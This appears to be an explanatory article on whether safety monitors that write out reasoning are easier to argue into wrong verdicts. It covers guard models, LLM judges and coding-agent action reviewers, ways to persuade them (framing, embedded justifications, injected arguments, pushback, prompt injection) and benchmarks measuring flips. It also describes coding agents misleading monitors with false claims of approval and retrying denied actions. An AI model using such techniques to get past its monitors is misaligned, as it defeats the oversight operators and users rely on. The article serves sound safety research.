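# Whether reasoning-based safety monitors are easier to argue into wrong verdicts

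## Safety monitors and the ways they can be persuaded

A safety monitor is an automatic system that reads a text or a proposed action and decides whether it is safe or allowed. Companies that run chatbots use monitors to screen both users' requests and the model's replies. Coding agents, which are language models that run commands and edit files on a user's computer, also have monitors that check risky commands before they are executed. In both settings, other software acts on the monitor's decision immediately, usually with nobody watching.

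*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions taken inside OpenAI by Codex, the company's coding agent. Of these, 9,280 stayed within a sandbox, a restricted area where the agent can do little damage, and needed no review. A monitor ruled on the other 720 and denied seven. Without the monitor, a person would have had to answer those 720 requests, and people answer such requests carelessly. Users of Claude Code, a rival agent, approve 97% of the permission prompts they see, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

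A monitor can block something harmless or let something harmful through. Some of these errors are plain mistakes, and others happen because someone chose words that led the monitor to the wrong verdict. Here, a monitor is persuaded when words change its verdict without changing the facts of the case. The term does not imply that the monitor believes anything. Researchers and developers disagree about whether monitors that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict are easier to persuade than monitors that return a label immediately.

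### How monitors produce a verdict

The simplest monitor is a keyword rule, which compares text with a list of patterns and returns a fixed response such as allow, ask or deny. Claude Code has rules of this kind. In its auto mode, where the agent works without asking the user for each permission, the user's "deny" and "ask" rules take effect before any model evaluates the command, according to Anthropic's configuration guide. Arguments can't change a keyword rule's verdict, because the rule has no means of processing them, but the person who writes the rule can make it too broad. Trębacz and colleagues found a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI whose rules allowed every command beginning with "python", which covers nearly anything a program can do.

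An encoder classifier is a language model, often a small one, that takes in a whole text at once, turns it into a list of numbers and computes a label from them without generating any text. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) introduces a current example, LeanGuard, which has 395 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). LeanGuard takes a user's prompt, with or without the chatbot's reply, and outputs three labels, which indicate whether the request is harmful, whether the reply is harmful, and whether the reply complied or refused.

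A guard model is a language model trained to screen prompts or replies for harmful content. Most guard models can generate text, but many generate very little. According to *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026), Llama Guard set this pattern in 2023 by taking a list of hazard categories and a conversation as input and returning "safe" or "unsafe", along with any categories the conversation violates. Qwen3Guard is a more recent model of the same kind. According to *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), one version generates a label in response to an instruction, and another checks a reply token by token while the chatbot is producing it.

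Typed decision models are the newest kind of safety monitor. Such a model takes a description of a situation, a question and a set of allowed answers, and returns a probability for each answer in a single pass (*Confidence Is Not a Promise*, 2026). The best known is Jev, from the company TypeSafe. *Introducing System One Models and Jev* (Almeida, 2026), the announcement by TypeSafe's founder, describes it as a model that gives up writing text in return for speed. Jev is a general tool, and it becomes a monitor when the question is whether something is allowed. The programmer Simon Willison points out in *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM* (2026) that if Jev marks a message as spam, nothing in the output shows which part of the message led to that verdict. Most typed decision models are built on ordinary language models. Perplexity Decider, for instance, is the open model Qwen3.8-27B with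 a decision component in place of its text output. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) can therefore compare a model that writes with a nearly identical one that does not.

An LLM judge is a general language model prompted to grade or compare texts. Petri, an open-source tool for testing how AI models behave, includes one. According to Meridian Labs' *Interpreting Results*, the judge scores the transcript of a simulated conversation from 1 to 10 on each of several kinds of behaviour, and gives a written justification with citations to the transcript. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5.

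The last type is the reasoning monitor, which writes out its reasoning in natural language before giving a verdict. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) describes the usual method, in which the model writes a chain of thought and software extracts the verdict from the last line. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents an open model that takes a developer's written policy and the content to check, then returns a conclusion and the reasoning behind it. OpenAI contrasts this with older classifiers, which don't take the policy as input and have to infer it from thousands of labelled examples.

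A reasoning trace is the text a model writes while working towards an answer. A language model generates each word from all the words before it, including its own, so the verdict depends partly on the trace. Na puts this in symbols. Let *x* be the text under review, *y* the verdict and *r* the trace. A single-pass classifier, meaning any monitor that returns a label or probability without writing reasoning first, computes *P(y | x)*, the probability of a verdict given the text. A reasoning monitor first generates *r* from *x* and then computes *P(y | x, r)*, so disputes about deliberation in monitors are about how *r* affects the verdict.

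The six kinds overlap. An LLM judge works like a reasoning monitor if it explains itself before ruling, as the judges in the experiments of Lukassen and colleagues do, but not if it rules first, since text written after a verdict cannot have shaped it. Labels can also be misleading. The developers of *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) at Alibaba call this guard model "reasoning-centric", but it takes its initial risk decision from the first token it generates and writes an explanation only on request, so for the purpose of persuasion that initial decision is single-pass. CoLaGuard, the guard in *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (2026), is harder to classify. Its training compresses written rationales into internal computation, so in use it takes several hidden steps and then writes only the label. It belongs with the monitors that write no reasoning, although "single-pass" describes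 it poorly.

Speed and computation strongly influence which kind of monitor an operator chooses. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 monitors from 17 developers and found that, for content moderation, specialised monitors ran about five times faster at the median than general models prompted to do the same job. Na estimates that a reasoning trace of a hundred or so tokens, on a model three times the size of LeanGuard, multiplies the computation by at least a hundred. Operators therefore tend to run a fast monitor first and use reasoning only on what it flags. OpenAI does this with its internal tool Safety Reasoner, but safety reasoning has still used up to 16% of total computation in some of its launches.

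### Four routes of persuasion

For example, an employee might claim back a dinner for two that cost more than the company's meal limit. An automatic checker has to rule whether the claim is within policy, and the correct ruling is no.

Framing changes how the case is described without adding a reason. For example, the employee might record the dinner as a client development session, which may be true. An embedded justification is a reason for a favourable verdict that appears in the material the checker is judging, such as a line in the notes field saying that every cheaper restaurant nearby was full. An injected argument comes from an outside party. For example, the restaurant might print a paragraph on its receipts about why such dinners are a normal business cost, and the employee might submit the receipt without noticing the paragraph. Pushback comes after the verdict, as when the checker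 rejects the claim and the employee replies that the decision is unfair without attaching anything new.

The cues that researchers try on LLM judges loosely fit this scheme. Lukassen and colleagues give judges two answers to the same question and rewrite one in an angry or cheerful tone, which is framing. A fake citation inside an answer works as an embedded justification. They also append a sentence claiming that most people prefer one of the answers. Like an injected argument, this claim comes from outside the answers, though it offers little reasoning.

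With coding agents, the interested party is often the agent itself, because training has pushed it towards finishing the task. The agent may use embedded justifications, such as asserting that the user implicitly approved an action earlier or that the files it wants to delete are certainly its own. Both examples come from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. An agent can also respond to a refusal by submitting a variant of the same request. This resembles pushback because the agent keeps asking, although each retry is a new request and not a reply to the monitor. Anthropic and OpenAI both limit such retries. Claude Code returns the decision to the user after three denials in a row or twenty in a session, while Codex, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, stops after three denials in a row or ten among the last fifty reviews.

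Injected instructions work differently from arguments. If the receipt contained a line ordering any software that processes it to approve the claim, the line would offer no reason for approval. It would work only if the checker obeyed text it was supposed to assess. Security researchers call this prompt injection, and Anthropic defends against it partly with a separate probe that scans web pages, files and other tool results for hijacking attempts before the agent reads them. Such a probe might not catch a paragraph that only argues for approval.

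New facts are different again, because they can justify changing a verdict. If the employee produces an email, sent before the dinner, in which a manager approved the higher price, the checker should reverse its verdict, and one that couldn't would be defective. Facts matter in the same way when a monitor judges an agent's actions. Sending code to a repository can be routine or a leak depending on whether the repository is public, and Anthropic's monitor now checks this before the command runs.

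The distinction between a fact and a justification is less clear than the email example suggests. A note in the claim saying that the manager approved is only an assertion by someone who wants the money. Until the checker sees the email, the note is an embedded justification. Many embedded justifications assert something that would settle the matter if it were true, so it matters a great deal whether a monitor can look things up or has to judge by how plausible a statement sounds. The Codex monitor can run read-only checks to fill in missing context, although OpenAI notes that it rarely does.

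### Deliberating and reading the interested party's reasons

Arguments about reasoning monitors often conflate writing out reasoning before giving a verdict with reading the reasons that the interested party has supplied. A designer can build a monitor that does either without the other, though it is natural to picture a monitor that reasons as one that also considers the party's case.

Claude Code's auto mode uses a two-stage monitor that doesn't see the agent's explanations for its actions. The first stage outputs a single yes-or-no token, and only the actions it flags go on to the second, which writes out reasoning. Before either stage runs, Anthropic removes the agent's prose and tool results, leaving the user's messages and the bare commands. Anthropic's stated purpose is that the monitor should "judge what the agent did, not what the agent said". By contrast, OpenAI gives the Codex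 monitor, which is a reasoning model, a compact transcript that typically includes the agent's visible messages and relevant tool results, but not the agent's hidden reasoning.

| | Reads the interested party's reasons | Does not read them |
|---|---|---|
| Writes reasoning first | Codex Auto-review | Claude Code auto mode, second stage |
| Writes no reasoning | LeanGuard, given a prompt that contains a justification | Claude Code auto mode, first stage |

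Trębacz and colleagues report that testers found cases in which the Codex monitor could be misled into approving commands. This doesn't establish whether deliberation is to blame, because the monitor both deliberates and reads the agent's explanations. Comparing the two stages of auto mode doesn't isolate the effect of deliberation either, although they receive the same input apart from a final instruction. The first stage is instructed to err on the side of blocking and the second to reason carefully, so they differ in caution as well as in deliberation. The second stage can also release actions that the first stage blocked, but it cannot block actions that the first stage allowed.

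Designers can withhold an agent's reasons from a monitor more easily than a chatbot user's. An agent's commentary on a command arrives separately from the command, so a designer can drop it. A chatbot user's request and the excuse for it usually arrive as one text, so a guard model has to process both before it can set the excuse aside. Withholding reasons also removes useful information, a loss Anthropic accepts. If an agent proposes to cancel a job that the user never named, a monitor that sees only user messages and commands cannot tell whether the agent looked the job up or invented it.

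### Three views of what deliberation does

There are three views on how reasoning affects a monitor that reads a justification in its input. The first is that reasoning makes the monitor easier to persuade. The monitor restates the justification in its own words, then reaches a verdict through a line of reasoning that the interested party in effect started. A single-pass classifier writes no reasoning that could be influenced this way. The second view is that reasoning protects the monitor, because writing things out gives it room to compare the justification with the policy and notice that the justification is irrelevant, whereas a quick label might reflect only a reassuring tone. The third view is that reasoning makes little difference. The model has in effect settled on a verdict by the time it has processed the input, the reasoning mostly rationalises that verdict, and how easily the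 monitor is persuaded depends on its training and the material it gets to read.

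## How persuadability is measured and what a fair comparison needs

The three views disagree about how often an argument changes a verdict that should have stayed the same. The obvious test is to show a monitor some items, show them again with an argument added to each, and calculate the share of verdicts that change, called the flip rate. This rate is simple to compute but easy to misread, and most of the measures below are meant to correct for that.

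### Chance changes and the excess

Language models often give different answers to identical input. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare the same 50 pairs of answers ten times each, at a setting meant to remove randomness, and found that 6.4% of verdicts changed on average. Ten of the 50 pairs produced all of the changes. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports a mean of 13.6%, and estimates that a majority vote needs 11 trials on average to reliably match the verdict of 50 trials. A researcher who added an argument to such a judge's input would see many changes that the argument didn't cause.

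Lukassen and colleagues correct for this by sending every original prompt twice. Let *yᵢ* be the first verdict on item *i*, *y′ᵢ* the verdict when the judge sees the identical prompt again, and *ŷᵢ* the verdict after the researcher adds a cue that shouldn't matter, such as a fake citation. Over *n* items, with 1[…] equal to 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise:

- Robustness rate: *RR* = (1/*n*) Σ 1[*ŷᵢ* = *yᵢ*]
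- Consistency on repetition: *CR* = (1/*n*) Σ 1[*y′ᵢ* = *yᵢ*]
- Excess: *E* = (1 − *RR*) − (1 − *CR*) = *CR* − *RR*

The raw flip rate is 1 − *RR*, and the noise floor is 1 − *CR*. The excess is therefore the share of verdicts that change with the cue minus the share that change with repetition alone.

*E* can be slightly too low, because a chance change sometimes undoes a change the cue caused. Suppose a judge changes 10 of 100 verdicts by chance and the cue changes 20 of 100. Chance reverses about 2 of those 20 and changes about 8 of the other 80, so the researcher sees 26 changes. Subtracting the noise floor gives an excess of 16, not 20. In general, if the cue changes a share *q* of verdicts and chance independently changes a share *r*, then *E* = *q*(1 − 2*r*). The excess never overstates the cue's effect, provided that chance changes verdicts as often on the altered prompts as on the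 repeated ones.

Noise matters a great deal for this subject because writing a reasoning trace can add to it. A model samples the words of its trace, and different traces can end in different verdicts. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a test of nine models by researchers at Meta, found that Grok-4.1 Reasoning changed 11.7% of its verdicts on identical input, while the non-reasoning version changed 3.1%. But in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, two independently drawn traces from one reasoning guard led to different verdicts on only 2.5% of texts. Most typed decision models repeat almost every verdict, so a raw flip rate makes them look better by comparison. The median typed decision model of Lukassen and colleagues looked more robust than the median LLM judge of 2026 in eight of eleven tests when measured by robustness rate, but in only three when measured by excess.

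With very consistent judges, by contrast, even a handful of changed verdicts is statistically significant. Lukassen and colleagues therefore report a bias only when the whole 95% interval for *E* lies above five percentage points. Of 88 pairings of a typed decision model with a test, 81 showed a significant excess, but only 43 met this criterion.

### Arguments that cannot do harm

Whether a cue causes errors depends on where the researcher puts it. Accuracy is the share of verdicts that are correct, calculated from *yᵢ* before the cue and *ŷᵢ* after it. When Lukassen and colleagues attached invented citations to the worse of two answers, the accuracy of the median typed decision model rose from 66% to 81%. When they attached them to the better answer, it fell to 41%. In both cases, the models were less likely to choose the answer with the citations. A benchmark that placed citations only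 on worse answers would have made fake citations appear to improve judgment.

A fair test of how easily a safety monitor is persuaded needs both harmful and harmless requests that include justifications. A justification can get a harmful request allowed, but in a harmless request a similar justification argues for the correct verdict, so a gullible monitor makes no mistake there. Its gullibility would go unnoticed in a test with only harmless requests. A monitor that distrusts all explanations would score well on a test with only harmful requests, even though it also blocks people who have honestly explained what they want.

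The direction of the flips matters for the same reason. *Jagged Judges* challenged whatever verdict the judge had given, and when the judges had only two options, more flips went towards the restrictive verdict ("unsafe" or "toxic") than towards the permissive one. If the first verdict was right, a flip to "unsafe" is a false alarm and a flip to "safe" is a missed harm. A single flip rate combines these errors, although their consequences for an operator would be very different.

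### Correction and capitulation

A flip is corrupting if it moves the verdict away from the correct label and corrective if it moves the verdict towards it. In *Jagged Judges*, 56 to 63% of flips were corrupting under scripted pushback, and 70% were when another language model adapted its arguments to the conversation.

Interpreting these shares requires knowing how accurate the judge was before the pushback. A judge that starts out right on 80% of items has four times as many right verdicts as wrong ones. If pushback flipped both kinds at the same rate, 80% of the flips would be corrupting. If only 60% were corrupting, the judge's accuracy would still fall, but its wrong verdicts would have flipped at a higher rate than its right ones.

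It is clearer to give two separate rates, as Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, do. Writing *t* for the correct answer, *a₀* for the model's first answer and *a₁* for its final one, they define:

- Harmful revision: *P*(*a₁* ≠ *t* | *a₀* = *t*), the share of initially correct answers that become wrong
- Beneficial revision: *P*(*a₁* = *t* | *a₀* ≠ *t*), the share of initially wrong answers that become correct

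In an experiment by Qu and colleagues, a model answered a question, read the answers of six simulated peers and then answered again. Harmful revision, where the model changed a right answer to a wrong one, rose from 15.6% when the peers were split to 62.9% when all six gave the same wrong answer. Beneficial revision, where it changed a wrong answer to the right one, rose from 32.7% to 51.5% when all six were right. Qu and colleagues note that the questions a model initially gets wrong are probably harder, which may account for some of the gap.

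For a monitor with two possible verdicts, harmful revision is the flip rate among verdicts that were correct. This rate has a noise floor of its own. Some first verdicts are correct by luck, and a second run with no argument would lose a few of them. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, deal with this by replaying the same conversation with the pushback line deleted and everything else identical. For each item *i* they take *rᵢ*, the share of replays that abandon the earlier answer, and compute

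Δ = (1/*n*) Σ (*rᵢ* with pushback − *rᵢ* without it).

They then separate right from wrong starting answers on arithmetic problems. When the user stated an opposing opinion, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up wrong answers 51 points more often than correct ones, and much of this came from replies in which it visibly recalculated. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave up correct answers about 16 points more often than wrong ones, mostly without showing any work. A plain flip rate would not distinguish recalculating from giving in to the user.

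### When a changed verdict is an error

Even a correct verdict should sometimes change, as the verdict on the dinner expense claim did once the manager's email turned up. In *Same Facts, Different Decision*, Wang, Chi and Jiang (2026) distinguish such cases from persuasion. They define the correct decision *D*\* as a rule *R* applied to the facts *F* of the case, so that *D*\* = *R*(*F*). Only some sources have the authority to supply or change the facts. A change of decision is legitimate if an authorised change of fact accounts for it, and is otherwise a manipulation.

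In the expense example, *R* is the company's meal policy, and *F* includes the price of the dinner and whether a manager approved it. The manager's email changes *F*, which the manager has the authority to do. The restaurant's paragraph about normal business costs changes neither *R* nor *F*. If the checker had correctly rejected the claim and then approved it after reading that paragraph, the approval would count as a manipulation.

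This definition lets a researcher count a flip as an error without judging the new verdict on its merits. If the first verdict was correct, and the added text comes from an unauthorised party and contains no new fact, then *R*, *F* and the correct verdict are all unchanged, so a monitor that has moved away from that verdict is wrong. If the added text does contain new facts, a flip may not be an error. Wang and colleagues re-ran an earlier attack on typed decision models. The attack permitted new facts in the added text, and an independent check found them in 99 of its 125 successes. Many of those changed decisions may have been reasonable responses to a different case.

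A drawback of the definition is that it classifies a change by its source, regardless of whether the change was an improvement. If a monitor's first verdict was wrong and it corrects the mistake after an outsider points it out, the correction counts as manipulation. The argument for counting flips as errors therefore applies only to verdicts that started out correct, and a monitor that ignored all outsiders would get a perfect score. Requiring that no facts be added also excludes many realistic justifications, such as a note in the expense claim saying that the manager approved. To include those, the test designer has to stipulate in advance that the assertion is false.

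### A worked comparison

In an invented example, two monitors each review 1,000 harmful items, first without and then with an argument for allowing them. For simplicity, the example assumes that a monitor that misses an item without the argument also misses it with the argument.

| Invented example | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Caught without the argument | 800 | 920 |
| Flip rate among those | 12% | 20% |
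| Lost to the argument | 96 | 184 |
| Caught with the argument | 704 | 736 |

Monitor B is easier to persuade, which is a weakness, but it lets through 32 fewer harmful items than the other monitor even when every harmful item comes with an argument. It would lose that lead only if its flip rate rose above about 23.5%. On this evidence, B is the better choice for an operator deciding between the two.

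Even that criticism may be unfair to B. Suppose B catches all 800 items that A catches and another 120 that A misses. Those 120 are likely to be difficult, and verdicts on difficult items flip more often. Huang and Zhang found that a mildly worded opposing opinion had an effect about 40 points larger on moral questions where a model was close to undecided than on questions it always answered the same way. In *Jagged Judges*, flip rates under scripted pushback were 5 to 13 points lower on a representative sample of one safety dataset than on the hard items the researchers had selected. So B might be argued out of its verdicts on 96 of the 800 shared items, the same 12% as A, and on 88 of the extra 120. B would then be no more persuadable than A on the items both judge correctly, and its overall rate would be worse only because it includes items that A misjudged from the start. Wang and colleagues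 avoid this problem by comparing models only on items that both answer correctly.

### Reasoning on and off, argument present and absent

Nothing in the example shows whether reasoning is responsible for the difference between A and B. To find that out, a researcher needs one base model that can run with and without reasoning, and has to test both versions with and without the argument. If B were simply A with reasoning switched on, the invented results would fill the four cells like this:

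| Harmful items caught | No argument | Argument |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning off | 80.0% | 70.4% |
| Reasoning on | 92.0% | 73.6% |

Let *C* be the share of harmful items caught. The effect of reasoning on persuadability is the difference between two differences:

*D* = (*C*[on, no argument] − *C*[on, argument]) − (*C*[off, no argument] − *C*[off, argument])

Here *D* = 18.4 − 9.6 = 8.8 percentage points. A positive *D* supports the view that deliberation makes a monitor easier to persuade, a negative *D* that it makes the monitor harder to persuade, and a *D* close to zero, with a narrow interval around it, that it changes little. Because *D* compares shares of items caught, chance changes in verdicts don't inflate it as they inflate a flip rate, although repeated runs still make it more precise. But *D* depends on the share of items each version caught before the argument. If the argument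 flipped 12% of correct verdicts in both versions, *D* would be 1.4 points because the reasoning version started with more correct verdicts. A careful study would also report the proportion of correct verdicts each version lost.

A fair comparison needs the same four cells for harmless items, with wrongly blocked items in place of caught ones. Otherwise a monitor that blocked everything would look ideal, since no argument could change its verdict. Na avoids this problem by measuring recall at a fixed false-positive rate. The researcher sets the monitor's threshold so that it blocks a chosen small share of harmless items, then measures how many harmful ones it catches. In a test of persuasion, the threshold should stay the same when the arguments are added. Setting the threshold is harder with reasoning monitors, because their scores tend to cluster near 0 and 1 and leave little room for adjustment.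 False alarms also matter more in deployment than in a balanced test set. The Codex monitor denies so few actions that even a small increase in wrongful denials could outnumber the actions it rightly stops.

A fair test includes neutral text of the same length as the argument, because extra words can move a verdict whatever they contain. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Rambling?*, found that meaningless padding could persuade models as well as coherent reasoning did. Lukassen and colleagues used a neutral control and found that notes saying an AI assistant belonged to a minority group changed some verdicts, but a note calling it a software engineer changed about as many. If the argument claims a source, the test also needs a version without the source. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) found that a wrong answer inserted once with no source moved a model in 91.6%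 of cases, compared with 51.3% when one named speaker gave it.

Most existing comparisons change other things along with the reasoning, and the vendor is the easiest to overlook. In *Jagged Judges*, the three models that ran with reasoning kept 79 to 81% of their verdicts under pressure on average, and the six that ran without it kept 42 to 70%. This gap may partly reflect differences between vendors, because the three models with reasoning came from xAI and Google, while every OpenAI and Anthropic model ran with reasoning off. Only the two Grok models allow a comparison within one vendor. The one that ran with reasoning kept 81% of its verdicts, and the one that ran without it kept 65%.

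The relationship between reasoning and persuadability can reverse with model size. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) tested models as legal decision-makers. Among large closed models, a higher reasoning setting was associated with lower persuadability in five of six comparisons, but among the smaller closed models and several open ones, more reasoning was associated with higher persuadability. A well-controlled experiment at one model size may therefore be weak evidence about another.

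Training and the grading prompt are harder to hold constant, even between a model and one derived from it. Unlike its base model, Perplexity Decider writes no explanation, but the two also differ in training, request format and how they produce a verdict. Lukassen and colleagues, who tested both, say they cannot tell from their design which of these explains a difference in bias. Format alone changed about 5% of the typed decision models' verdicts.

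Turning reasoning off in a finished model keeps the weights identical, but it may handicap a model that learned to rely on reasoning. Training two versions from the same base, one with reasoning and one without, avoids that handicap, but the versions then differ in training. Na takes the second approach, using the same data and schedule for both versions, but tests them only without an added argument.

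## The case that deliberation makes a monitor easier to persuade

The view that deliberation makes monitors easier to persuade depends on repeated exposure to the justification. A reasoning monitor reads it in the input and may read it again in its own trace.

### How a justification gets into the trace

In the expense example, the employee writes in a note that every cheaper restaurant nearby was full. A reasoning monitor might start its trace with the meal limit, then write that the employee had no cheaper option, conclude that enforcing a limit nobody could have kept would be unfair, and approve the claim. The policy contains no such exception. In the second step, the monitor restates the employee's assertion as fact, without noting that it came from someone who wants the money. The note also diverts the rest of the trace from whether the policy covers the meal to whether the employee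 had a choice.

A copied step can affect the verdict just as a step the monitor worked out for itself would. Let *x*, *r* and *y* again be the text, the trace and the verdict, and let *z* be an argument that somebody adds to the text. Averaged over all the traces a monitor might write, the argument changes the probability of a verdict by

*P(y | x, z)* − *P(y | x)* = Σᵣ [*P(y | x, z, r)* − *P(y | x, r)*] *P(r | x, z)* + Σᵣ *P(y | x, r)* [*P(r | x, z)* − *P(r | x)*]

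The first sum is the argument's effect on the verdict for a given trace. The second is its effect from changing which traces the monitor is likely to write. A single-pass classifier writes no trace, so it has no second sum.

The way developers train reasoning models, which are language models trained to write a long trace before answering, gives some reason to worry that a monitor will borrow bad steps from the argument it is judging. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) points out that this training typically rewards correct final answers without supervising the steps. A model that borrowed a bad step and still got the right answer would receive the full reward. A borrowed step can also be hard to detect later, because everything after it may be consistent with it. Tu and colleagues describe a trace that assigns a song to the wrong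 album at the start and then builds a coherent story on that mistake.

But the equation doesn't settle the question, because the second sum can be negative. For example, the monitor might copy the note about full restaurants into its trace and then observe that the policy makes no exception for full restaurants. If monitors build on copied justifications more often than they reject them, arguments should overturn more of a model's correct verdicts when it reasons than when it doesn't. Detailed arguments should also overturn more correct verdicts than bare assertions do, since they contain more steps to copy.

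### The THEATER benchmark

In *Towards Evaluating Fake Reasoning Bias in Language Models*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) compared ten reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, with seven standard models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, on a benchmark called THEATER. Each model judged which of two answers was better, on 100 items from each of eight datasets. Four datasets contained pairs in which one answer counts as preferable. The other four contained exam questions in mathematics, chemistry, history and psychology, each with the correct answer and one wrong one.

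The researchers added short cues to these items, phrases that resemble someone pausing to think or reconsider but contain no reasoning. In separate tests, they added fabricated reasoning for the wrong answer, which was either a bare endorsement, an argument in several steps, or an argument that appeared to revise an earlier opinion.

The short cues lowered accuracy by 10 to 15% in the worst cases. On the preference tasks, o1's accuracy fell from 0.79 to 0.65. Wang, Tang and colleagues report that standard models kept their verdicts about ten percentage points more often than reasoning models did. The view that reasoning is to blame gets particular support from R1-32B, which DeepSeek made by training a standard model, Qwen2.5-32B, on reasoning traces. The two models had similar accuracy, but R1-32B kept its verdicts nearly 15 percentage points less often.

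These figures are raw robustness rates, not corrected for chance. The researchers didn't send the original prompts a second time, as Lukassen and colleagues did, and they ran every model at a setting that makes its output vary. The gap reaches ten points in only one of the eight dataset averages and is between three and five points in the other seven, with a mean of 4.6. *Jagged Judges* found a larger gap than that between the reasoning and non-reasoning versions of Grok-4.1 when it just repeated the input.

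THEATER's accuracy figures suggest the opposite. Averaged over the eight datasets and three short cues, accuracy fell from 80% to 74% for standard models and from 75% to 71% for reasoning models. On the preference tasks alone, where the paper says reasoning models dropped more sharply, the same averages show a loss of about seven points for standard models and five for reasoning models. The judges chose between two answers, so every changed verdict either introduced an error or corrected one, and the averages imply how many did each. About 11% of standard models' verdicts changed from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right, compared with about 12% and 8% for reasoning models. Most of the reasoning models' extra changes were therefore corrections. Random variation in verdicts would produce a similar pattern, with more changes in both directions and little net loss.

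Standard models were slightly more robust to fabricated reasoning on preference tasks, and reasoning models were much more robust on factual ones. The paper gives detailed results for the preference set (about truthfulness) and the factual set (the chemistry questions) that the short cues had affected most.

| Mean accuracy with fabricated reasoning | Standard models | Reasoning models |
|---|---|---|
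| Truthfulness preferences: bare endorsement | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Truthfulness preferences: several steps | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Truthfulness preferences: apparent change of mind | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| Chemistry: bare endorsement | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| Chemistry: several steps | 0.43 | 0.59 |
| Chemistry: apparent change of mind | 0.39 | 0.58 |

The two groups had nearly equal accuracy on both datasets before the short cues (0.65 and 0.63 on preferences, 0.78 and 0.76 in chemistry), so higher initial accuracy is unlikely to explain the gap in chemistry. The gap more plausibly arises because a reasoning model can solve the chemistry problem and compare its own result with the fabricated one. It has no such check when deciding which of two replies is preferable. Safety monitors face both kinds of question. A monitor can often work out whether a command deletes files outside a project folder, but judging whether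 a violent story goes too far is closer to a preference.

DeepSeek's R1 and V3 are the closest pair of large models in the benchmark, since R1 was built on V3's base version, and their results don't support the view either. With the three kinds of fabricated reasoning, V3's accuracy in chemistry was 0.26 to 0.37, and R1's was 0.80 to 0.84. On the truthfulness preferences, R1 matched V3 in one test and beat it in the other two.

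The bare endorsement did the most harm to reasoning models on preference tasks. The models kept only 40% of their verdicts after reading it, compared with 60% after reading the reflective argument, in which the writer appears to change their mind. If the harm came from models copying steps, the bare endorsement should have been the least harmful, because it contains almost nothing to copy. Wang, Tang and colleagues suggest that the reflective argument did less harm because it includes some self-checking, which may have weakened the argument.

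Newer models generally did better. On the truthfulness preferences with fabricated reasoning, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 had an accuracy between 0.31 and 0.62. GPT-5, a reasoning model OpenAI released eight months later, scored between 0.61 and 0.80. Wang, Tang and colleagues conclude that training and design limit performance more than size does. Developers have since replaced the models tested in THEATER with newer ones, so the benchmark is better evidence of how reasoning models can fail than of how often current ones do.

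### What the traces contain

OpenAI doesn't publish its models' traces, so Wang, Tang and colleagues examined those of DeepSeek-R1 and another open reasoning model, QwQ-32B. With short cues, the traces contained fewer expressions of doubt. In one case the number fell from four to one, and an expression of confidence appeared. When given fabricated reasoning, the models repeated some of its phrases and flawed steps in their own analysis. In one trace, R1 noted that experts supposedly preferred one answer and wrote that it still had to reason the matter through, but it finished by explaining why experts would prefer that answer. In a chemistry problem, R1's trace was 1,485 words long with the fabricated reasoning and 2,333 without it, possibly because the model relied on the supplied method and did less reasoning of its own.

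These traces show the process the view describes, but only in six selected cases, and Wang, Tang and colleagues don't report how often it happens. In the examples for two of the three short cues, the model still chooses the correct answer. Shared wording is also ambiguous, because a monitor has to restate an argument to refute it. A stronger test would collect many traces for the same item and check whether those that restate the argument end in the wrong verdict more often than the others.

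The paper also describes reasoning models as less robust the more they think. It bases this partly on one preference test in which a prompt to self-reflect lowered their accuracy by eight points, but one model, o1-mini, accounts for almost all of that drop.

### Judges that read an answer's reasoning

Unlike the arguments in THEATER, which were fabricated to mislead, the reasoning that Tu and colleagues studied was not written to persuade a judge. They had the small model Qwen3-8B answer 500 factual questions, and it got 23.2% right. They then asked ten judges whether each answer was correct, showing them either the answer alone or the answer with the reasoning that had produced it. The table gives the results for five of the judges, converted to shares of the wrong and the correct answers.

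| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, answer alone | Wrong answers accepted, with reasoning | Correct answers rejected, answer alone | Correct answers rejected, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 86% | 16% | 4% |
| Llama3-8B | 77% | 92% | 10% | 3% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 29% | 11% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% | 23% | 9% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 8% | 9% | 44% |

The weak judges accepted nearly everything once they had read the reasoning. The strong judges, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, used it to find errors, but they also rejected many more correct answers, perhaps because a correct answer can come with flawed reasoning. Even they accepted more answers when the reasoning came from DeepSeek-V3.1, a much more capable model than Qwen3-8B. Tu and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek-V3.1's wrong answers came with reasoning that looked sound.

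A judge can become less critical and still appear to improve if most of the answers it judges are correct. On an easier dataset of school arithmetic problems, Qwen3-8B had answered 94% correctly. When the same model judged those answers, it accepted 74% of them without the reasoning and 99% with it, and its accuracy as a judge rose from 75% to 95%.

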